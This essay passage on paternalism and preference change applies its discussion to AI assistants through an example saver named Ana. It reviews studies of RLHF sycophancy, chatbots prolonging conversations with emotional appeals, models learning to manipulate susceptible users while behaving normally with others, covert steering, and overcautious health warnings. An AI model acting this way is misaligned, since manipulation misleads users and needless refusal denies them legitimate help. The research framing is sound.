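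*Paternalistic Interventions* (Bartling and Srinivasan, 2025) found, in a large American sample, that people preferred information to restriction, whether they were giving help or receiving it. Recipients also wanted more help when they had the right to refuse it. Ana may therefore be more willing to accept her brother's help if he tells her that she can say no.

### When help changes the want itself

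The methods so far mostly change what Ana believes or does. Some help also changes what she wants, and then we can't use her wishes as a fixed standard for judging that help.

Jon Elster discussed one such change in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive when a person unconsciously stops wanting what she can't have. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to be content with what is possible, which he thought could be a form of freedom. He also distinguished it from learning, which isn't undone when a person's options change. Someone who comes to prefer town life after trying both town and country will still prefer it if she has to move back to the country, but the fox would change his mind about the grapes if he could reach them.

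By this standard, Ana's indifference to saving would be adaptive if it came from growing up among people no bank would serve and disappeared once she had an account. But how a preference arose doesn't show that anything is wrong with it. A man with no ear for music may stop wanting to be an opera singer without noticing, and be no worse off.

Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), judged adaptive preferences by what people miss out on. One of her examples is Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for many years. The men earned more than the women, and only men could be promoted to skilled work. Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum argued that Jayamma's acceptance was no reason to leave the arrangement alone, and that governments should secure certain central capabilities for everyone, such as being able to be healthy and to seek work on equal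 terms. People could then decide for themselves whether to use these capabilities, which answers much of the worry about paternalism, although someone still has to choose the list.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader objected to the idea that people with such preferences lack autonomy. She argued that a woman who puts up with unfair treatment may have thought carefully and chosen the best option available. A wife who gives her husband the larger share of the food, for example, may know that she is hungry and that she depends on his goodwill. Anyone who treats her as brainwashed will misunderstand her situation, and may make it worse by telling her to stand up for herself.

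Khader instead calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it under conditions that didn't support her flourishing, and she would probably change it after reflection and under better conditions. Only the person herself can show whether she would change it, so a helper has to improve her conditions and talk with her before he can be confident. This makes Khader's test slower than Nussbaum's list but much harder to abuse. Both philosophers favour adding options over removing them. For Ana, that would mean giving her access to a good savings account and leaving the lottery available while she finds out whether she likes the account.

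### Gratitude after the change

Suppose Ana's brother goes further and takes 10 dollars from her every Friday for a year. By December she has 520 dollars, has come to value security, and thanks him. That outcome doesn't by itself prove that he was right.

Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), suggested that parents are justified in restricting their children partly by "future-oriented consent", meaning what the child will later come to welcome. Later approval is sometimes good evidence that the help benefited the person. The man pulled back from the unsafe bridge thanks his rescuer because he already wanted to stay out of the river. But if the help itself produces the approval, as with Huxley's conditioned citizens, the person would be grateful whether or not the help was good for her, so her gratitude shows only that the change worked.

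The problem is worst for transformative experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes these as experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise and also change her core preferences. Falling in love and having a child are common examples. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that for such decisions, the standard of making people better off by their own judgement has no unique answer, because people might be happy either way. If Ana became a saver, she would be glad that her brother took the money, but she might have been just as glad of her Fridays if he had left her alone. Paul and Sunstein think that other measures of welfare may settle some of these cases, but using them means no longer relying on the person's own verdict.

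This doesn't make every change of values suspect. Education changes what children want, and no one can ask a five-year-old to approve his future tastes. But we can ask adults, so Ana's brother should ask her before the year begins. He can't tell her what being a saver will feel like, but he can tell her that she may stop enjoying the draw and let her decide whether to take that risk.

This agreement counts for more than a good outcome because, as Marshall explains, informed consent can remove the disrespect in an act altogether, whereas good consequences only outweigh it, so the helper may still owe an apology. If Ana's brother simply took the money, he owes her an apology even if she is delighted, but he would not owe one if she had agreed in January, even if she had hated every week until December.

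He should also be open about his methods. If he plans to introduce her to thrifty friends, hoping she will pick up their habits, he should be willing to say so. According to Caplan's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5*, Rizzo and Whitman use similar tests to identify harmless interventions, such as whether the person invited the help and whether it is voluntary.

Finally, he should choose a method she can reverse, especially if neither of them knows how she will respond. A savings account she can close is better in this respect than a five-year bond. But even if she can go back to the lottery, she may not enjoy it as she used to. The more likely a method is to change her tastes permanently, the less he can rely on her being able to change her mind later, and the more he needs her agreement at the start.

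## AI assistants and the mistakes of the people they serve

Ana's brother can ask her what she wants, but a company that builds an AI system has to decide how the system should treat the mistakes of millions of people it will never meet. It makes much of that decision during training, when it chooses what to count as success. Many companies count what users click on or approve of, which builds in the assumption that behaviour shows what people want, even if nobody at the company believes it.

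### Learning from clicks

A video platform can record how long someone watches, but not whether she was glad she did. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how a platform that relies on such records can serve its users badly even if it cares only about their happiness. The paper compares the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of chips. He could refill a salad bowl without much worry, but refilling the chips may either give her more of what she loves or make things worse for her if she hoped he would take the bowl away.

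In their model, a user looks at one item after another. Her forward-looking side decides whether to visit the platform at all, but her impulsive side can keep her there. While she is interested, each item is worth v to her on average and costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, there is a probability q that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her but still cost W. She can leave at that point only if the latest item doesn't appeal to her impulsive side, and with probability p it does. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. On average:

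- the number of items she looks at is 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- the value of the visit to her is (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the time she wanted to spend, and the second covers the time she spent because she couldn't make herself leave. If a visit would have negative value for her, she doesn't visit.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so that she wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each. The platform then makes its content more moreish:

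| Moreishness (p) | Items she looks at | Value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because she stays away | 0 |

A platform that maximises the length of her visits will extend them to 15 items, at which point a visit is worth nothing to her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising visit length always reduces the value of a visit to zero when moreishness is the only thing the platform can change. If the platform goes slightly further, she quits altogether, after a long rise in engagement that looked like growing enthusiasm.

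The platform could also have reached 14 items by holding her interest for longer, which would have made the visit worth 7 to her instead of 1. The platform can't use the length of her visits to distinguish these cases, and neither could a well-meaning outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to reorder her feed according to her past activity. The platform also can't assume that tempting content is bad, because such content is sometimes more enjoyable too, and then engagement and value rise together up to a point.

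Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's actual preferences are those of her forward-looking side. This assumption is normative, but a user who deletes her account gives at least some behavioural evidence for it.

The model describes feeds, but a chatbot can also make it hard to leave. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research finding that AI companions, chatbots people use for company, can prolong a conversation by making emotional appeals when a user says goodbye.

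### Learning from approval

Developers of AI assistants mostly rely on people's approval rather than time spent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring answers. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that score highly.

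A standard formula gives the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), where r(A) and r(B) are the answers' scores. If people choose an answer that agrees with them over an accurate one 60% of the time, the reward model has to score the agreeable answer about 0.41 higher to match their choices. An assistant trained only to maximise its score would then give the agreeable answer every time, not just 60% of the time. In practice, developers limit how far this training can change the assistant and combine it with other signals, but the training still pushes the assistant towards agreement.

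The raters' tendency to prefer answers that agree with them counts as information about which answer is better. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, since behaviour alone can't show whether a choice reflects what someone wants or a mistake.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. Users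 in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers had felt it was slightly off.

Sycophancy is hard to measure because an assistant that changes its answer when a user objects may be right to do so. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked three assistants mathematical and medical questions and then challenged their answers. The assistants gave in 58% of the time, moving to a correct answer in 44% of all cases and to a wrong one in 15%. Moving to a wrong answer is the clearer failure, but an assistant that accepts good objections only because it accepts every objection isn't much use either. Newer models have since replaced all three assistants.

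### What flattery does to the user's judgement

People don't seem to discount flattery from AI assistants. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

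Cheng and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, so any participants who were in the right should have been about equally common in both groups, and the difference between the groups came from the chatbot. Participants rated the flattering chatbot higher, so a developer who trains on such ratings would reinforce the behaviour that misled them.

Warning people about a sycophantic AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect them from its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a personal problem with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. Warning labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its effect on them. Similarly, in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people whose advice drew on their own context said they felt more influenced by the AI, but noticing the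 influence didn't appear to protect them from it. Their ratings of the AI didn't detectably change, so a developer who looked only at ratings would have missed the effect.

Laboratory studies can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, used automated tools to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, by whether they could lead users to hold distorted beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their own values. The study found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in about one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about one in 6,000. The rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In some of these, Claude wrote complete messages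 to a partner or relative, which users appear to have sent word for word.

These figures measure potential rather than actual harm, since the researchers could rarely see what people did afterwards. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than others. Ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that a user had acted on a distorted value judgement or done something that didn't fit their values. But users who had apparently come to believe something false and acted on it still gave high ratings. This is to be expected, because people can regret a message they sent without learning anything new about the world, but they can't regret a false belief until they find out it is false. Ratings are therefore least useful for detecting false beliefs, which would be the easiest of these errors to correct.

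### What developers tell their assistants to do

Developers now publish rules that address these problems. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company aims for when it trains Claude. In the announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (22 January 2026), Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document.

Anthropic wants Claude to let users decide matters that fall within "their own life and purview". If Claude disagrees with how a user wants to fix a piece of code, for instance, it can say so but should then try to fix it the user's way. Anthropic also wants Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

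Anthropic's guidance also draws on the idea of an informed preference, treating reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but if she has said that she wants to improve, she might not endorse having Claude write it for her. Anthropic tells Claude not to go further than is reasonable in guessing what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. In Yudkowsky's terms, Claude may extrapolate a user's wishes a short distance, to conclusions she would readily accept.

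The constitution's standard of honesty is stricter than most people's. It rules out white lies and true statements chosen to give a false impression. The constitution also includes a useful test for influence. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling the person how it is influencing her, something has probably gone wrong. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Anthropic generally prefers Claude to err on the side of her autonomy.

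OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes it as a formal framework for how models follow instructions, resolve conflicts and "respect user freedom". OpenAI greatly expanded the Spec in February 2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted its warning against an assistant that behaves like "a sponge that doles out praise". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists that version's rules, which include "Do not lie", "Don't be sycophantic" and "Highlight possible misalignments". The last rule requires the assistant to speak up if a conversation seems to be heading away from the user's long-term goals, then accept her decision if she rejects the suggestion. OpenAI also treats it as a kind of lying to deliberately withhold information that would change a user's understanding.

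The companies differ in how much of this a user can waive. In the 2025 version of the Spec, the rules against lying and sycophancy were "user-level" defaults, so a user could override them with an explicit instruction. Anthropic treats honesty as nearly absolute, though it doesn't count role-play that a user has asked for as lying. OpenAI's approach has some merit, since Ana might knowingly want a chatbot that cheers her on every Friday. But she would have to know what she was giving up, and the warning labels experiment suggests that knowing this might not protect her judgement.

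### Replacing preferences with another standard

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles rather than aim at users' preferences. The people affected would negotiate these standards. People already judge human advisers this way. A financial adviser who recommends a bad investment can't defend himself by saying the client seemed to want it, and he doesn't need a theory of the client's true self to know that he must disclose the risks.

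This is attractive for a general assistant because the assistant can act well without deciding which of Ana's wishes is the real one. But roles leave many decisions open. A financial planner should mention the odds without being asked, while nobody expects this of a shop assistant who sells tickets, and an AI assistant can do both jobs in one conversation.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object to leaving the standards to negotiation, because the parties may have bad values. They propose a minimum that no user's or community's preferences can override. The assistant should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond this minimum, it can adapt to different values and conventions.

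Kazeev and Phan's best argument is that people say they want accuracy from AI when they think about it, but in the moment they reward answers that feel right. Training an assistant on those rewards therefore ignores a preference that people sincerely state. Kazeev and Phan also point out that an assistant trained only on outcomes would learn to exaggerate how well a treatment works, because exaggeration can get patients to take it. They call sycophancy and paternalism "mirror images" because the sycophant deceives people to win their approval and the paternalist deceives them for their own good. Treating honesty as a constraint, rather than as one good to weigh against others, rules out both kinds of deception.

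The floor works well for Ana's odds, which are a matter of fact, but it helps less once she knows them. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines what counts as a competent answer, but Ana wants both to play and to save, and the assistant still has to decide which goal to serve. They accept that the floor doesn't settle choices between contested goals, which are a matter of values.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) say developers should build AI systems that actively support human flourishing, which includes health, close relationships and a sense of purpose, rather than aim only to avoid harm and error. They compare this to the growth of positive psychology, which studied what makes lives go well after psychologists had spent decades mostly studying what goes wrong.

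An assistant with this aim might decide that it knows better than Ana what a flourishing life would be. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge this danger and distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". In consented guidance, a user authorises the system to help her act in line with her higher-order goals, as Ana does when she gives her brother the cash. In technocratic imposition, someone else defines or enforces those goals for her. People who just want a system that follows instructions could have one.

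This is a good answer for users who make the choice, but many people never change the default settings. If a company made guidance towards flourishing the default, it would in practice be imposing it on them. The same is true of a default that only follows instructions or keeps people engaged. A developer has to pick something, just as the cafeteria director has to put some food at the front. But an assistant, unlike a cafeteria counter, can ask each person whether she wants help with her goals or just an answer.

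### The harm that caution does

Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper about health advice, that overcautious answers do harm, especially to people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. An assistant that is unsure therefore can't always safely fall back on a warning. Telling someone with an extreme fear of contamination that it is better to be safe than sorry can strengthen her compulsion. She may then clean until her skin is damaged, seek tests she doesn't need, or avoid a clinic she should visit. Guo, Du and colleagues suspect that some of this caution protects companies from liability more than it protects users.

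The researchers tried 21 questions on the web versions of three chatbots in August 2025. Two people with current or past obsessive-compulsive disorder helped write the questions, and the researchers labelled the answers with tags such as "catastrophic thinking" and "acknowledge low risk". The demonstration was small, and two raters agreed only moderately on the labels. The questions also tested only for too much caution, so the results couldn't show how many other people the same warnings would protect. But showing that a warning can hurt someone doesn't require a large sample. Anthropic accepts a more general version of this point, telling Claude that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

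An overcautious adviser is also biased. If Ana thinks she is ten times as likely to win as she really is, and an assistant implies that anyone who buys a ticket risks losing their home, the assistant has replaced one error about probability with another.

### What users say they want

Users ask for accuracy more than anything else. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed short answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness came first at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted expert consensus, others wanted all sides of an argument, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought others were censoring.

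People most often rejected AI that influences users, a category in which the researchers included bias. About 18% of respondents objected to such influence, and fewer than 1% asked for it. Many objectors wanted the AI to leave the decision to the person. The answers averaged 40 words, so people who didn't mention influence may have thought of something else first. The answers also show only what people say they want, and the experiments on sycophancy show that people may reward the opposite when they get it. That is a reason to check assistants against what people ask for, rather than to conclude that people don't mean what they say.

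People don't necessarily want an adviser who agrees with them either. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people, then showed each of them AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For someone who puts family first, one adviser recommended keeping the time because being present matters. Another also recommended keeping the time, but because it would leave her free for a bigger job later. A third recommended the promotion because the money would help her care for her family.

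When Park and colleagues had participants choose whom to ask for advice, 40% of the choices went to the adviser who shared the participant's values but recommended the opposite decision, more than went to either of the other two. This suggests that many people value an argument from premises they accept more than confirmation of what they were likely to do. It doesn't quite prove that they welcome disagreement, because the researchers inferred the "opposite" decision from a questionnaire about values, and a participant might have favoured that decision anyway.

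The preference weakened when participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks. When they would only consult an adviser, 12% wanted none at all, compared with 38% when it would act for them on its own. So Ana might welcome an assistant that uses her own love of excitement to argue that she should keep her savings, but still not want it to move the money.

### Persuasive skill and scale

An assistant that tells people they are wrong also has to be believed, and AI systems are good at this. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed their reasons with a chatbot, which answered with specific evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. On Strawson's account, this treats people with respect, because the chatbot reasoned with them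 instead of managing them.

In a follow-up, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues told a chatbot to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. A version with its safeguards removed raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version had similar effects. Participants rated the chatbot more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy. Instructing it to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and a later conversation could reverse the increase in belief.

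*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI model with human persuaders who were paid for success. Both tried to persuade quiz-takers to choose either the right answer or a wrong one. The AI was more successful at both, so people earned more when it steered them towards the truth and less when it steered them away. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

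AI can also change what people do without changing what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but its effects on attitudes didn't predict its effects on behaviour. It changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, and behaviour mainly among those who already did. The researchers paid participants to talk to the AI, so it might have less effect on people who are free to ignore it. Even so, a developer who checks only whether an assistant distorted Ana's beliefs about lotteries could miss that it led her to buy more tickets.

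*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in which people discuss policy, finance or health with a model, or read about the topic on cards. The researchers measure how much people change their beliefs or behaviour. These measures don't separate good influence from bad, and the researchers call the result "persuasive" rather than manipulative efficacy because honest arguments can produce it too.

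Openness is one way to tell the difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade makes it less persuasive. Yet warning labels have been found not to reduce the influence of sycophantic AI, perhaps because people find it easier to resist someone who wants to change their mind than someone who agrees with them. If so, disclosure would protect Ana better from an assistant that disapproves of lotteries than from one that shares her optimism.

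Scale makes each of these effects more serious. A brother who misjudges Ana harms one person, but if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, a problem affecting one conversation in 1,300 would occur about 77,000 times. An assistant's mistaken view of what counts as an error would also reach everyone at once, so every contented lottery player would get the same unwanted lecture. A law has this problem too, but an assistant can find out what each person knows and wants before it responds.

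### Systems that alter the preferences they serve

Training on approval has a further problem if the assistant can change what people approve of. Suppose Ana can use either of two apps, and gives each a weekly rating out of ten. The ratings are invented:

| App | Her rating today | Her rating after three months of using it |
|---|---|---|
| A savings coach | 6 | 7 |
| A lottery companion that makes her love the draw | 3 | 9 |

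A system that maximises her future ratings will choose the lottery companion, which earns high ratings by turning her into someone who likes it. If the system goes by her present ratings instead, it will choose the savings coach, but the same rule would stop it from ever introducing her to anything she has not yet learned to enjoy.

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that a person has one fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the reward function change over time, partly in response to what the AI system does. The paper compares eight definitions of what the system should aim for, such as satisfying the person's initial preferences or whatever preferences she has at each moment. Every definition either permits influence that the person wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious to be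 useful.

Ana's brother had the same difficulty with her gratitude after a year of forced saving, but he knew he was trying to change her. An AI system could change its users without anyone planning it, because changing them is one way to get a higher score. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Real users may be harder to exploit than simulated ones, but the experiment shows why an average satisfaction score or a spot check of ordinary conversations could miss this manipulation.

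Consent can help here, as it does between Ana and her brother, but she can't consent to an app changing what she likes if the app never tells her that it may.

### Ana asks for a plan

Suppose Ana has saved 2,000 dollars and asks an AI assistant to plan how to spend it all on lottery tickets. That buys 1,000 tickets. Their chance of winning the million is about one in 2,000, and she can expect to get back 500 dollars on average. By her own reckoning, the chance is one in 200. The assistant can't tell from her request whether she has the odds wrong or knows them and wants to play anyway:

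| What the assistant does | If she has the odds wrong | If she knows the odds and wants to play |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the plan and says nothing | She will probably lose her savings because of an error it could have corrected | She gets what she wants |
| States the odds and makes the plan | She can change her mind before she spends anything | She gets what she wants and reads a sentence she didn't need |
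| Refuses | She may keep her money, or buy the tickets without help and still not know the odds | She loses help with a legal purchase |
| Steers her away covertly | She may keep her money, along with her false belief | It tricks her out of something she wanted |

Making the plan without comment is like handing Fred the empty box. Ana still has the final say, but she misunderstands what she is buying. Saying nothing is also poor planning, since anyone who plans how to spend 2,000 dollars should say what the money is likely to achieve.

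Stating the odds does little harm if she already knows them and could save her 1,500 dollars on average if she doesn't. The most relevant figure is the chance that her plan will pay off, so the assistant could tell her that in 1,999 cases out of 2,000 she would win nothing and lose her savings. It could ask whether she needs the money for anything else, and suggest buying 50 tickets first so that she can stop if she changes her mind. If she still wants all 1,000, it should make the plan. Repeating the odds every time she mentions the lottery would add no information and could be paternalistic, even though the odds are accurate.

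Refusing is at least open, so Ana knows that the assistant won't help and can go elsewhere. Refusing makes sense for lethal requests, like Fred's request to his genie. It protects Ana very little when she wants lottery tickets, because the shop will sell them to her anyway. The case for refusing is stronger if she has told the assistant that she can't control her gambling, or that the 2,000 dollars is her rent. Even then, the assistant should tell her why it won't make the plan, give her the odds and offer to help her find support.

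The assistant could steer Ana covertly by claiming that it can't find any lottery information, padding the plan with so many tedious steps that she gives up, or telling her only about winners whose lives fell apart. If done skilfully, this might keep more money in her account than stating the odds would. It might also go unnoticed, since *When History Overrides Intent* cites research in which users mistook some manipulative chatbot behaviours for ordinary assistance. But if the assistant has misread her, she can't correct a mistake she doesn't know about, and she loses something she wanted without learning why. If she discovers the steering, she has less reason to believe the assistant the next time it tells her the odds.

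The case is harder if Ana knows the odds and told the same assistant on Sunday that she wants to save. It can remind her of this and ask whether she has changed her mind, which a shop assistant couldn't do. If she says yes, it should help her, unless she asked it on Sunday to refuse. If she did, and the assistant controls her account, the arrangement is like the one with her brother, but for 2,000 dollars, and the assistant should keep to it. But it should have told her on Sunday how she could cancel the arrangement, for instance with a day's notice, so that she could still reach her savings if she really did change her mind.
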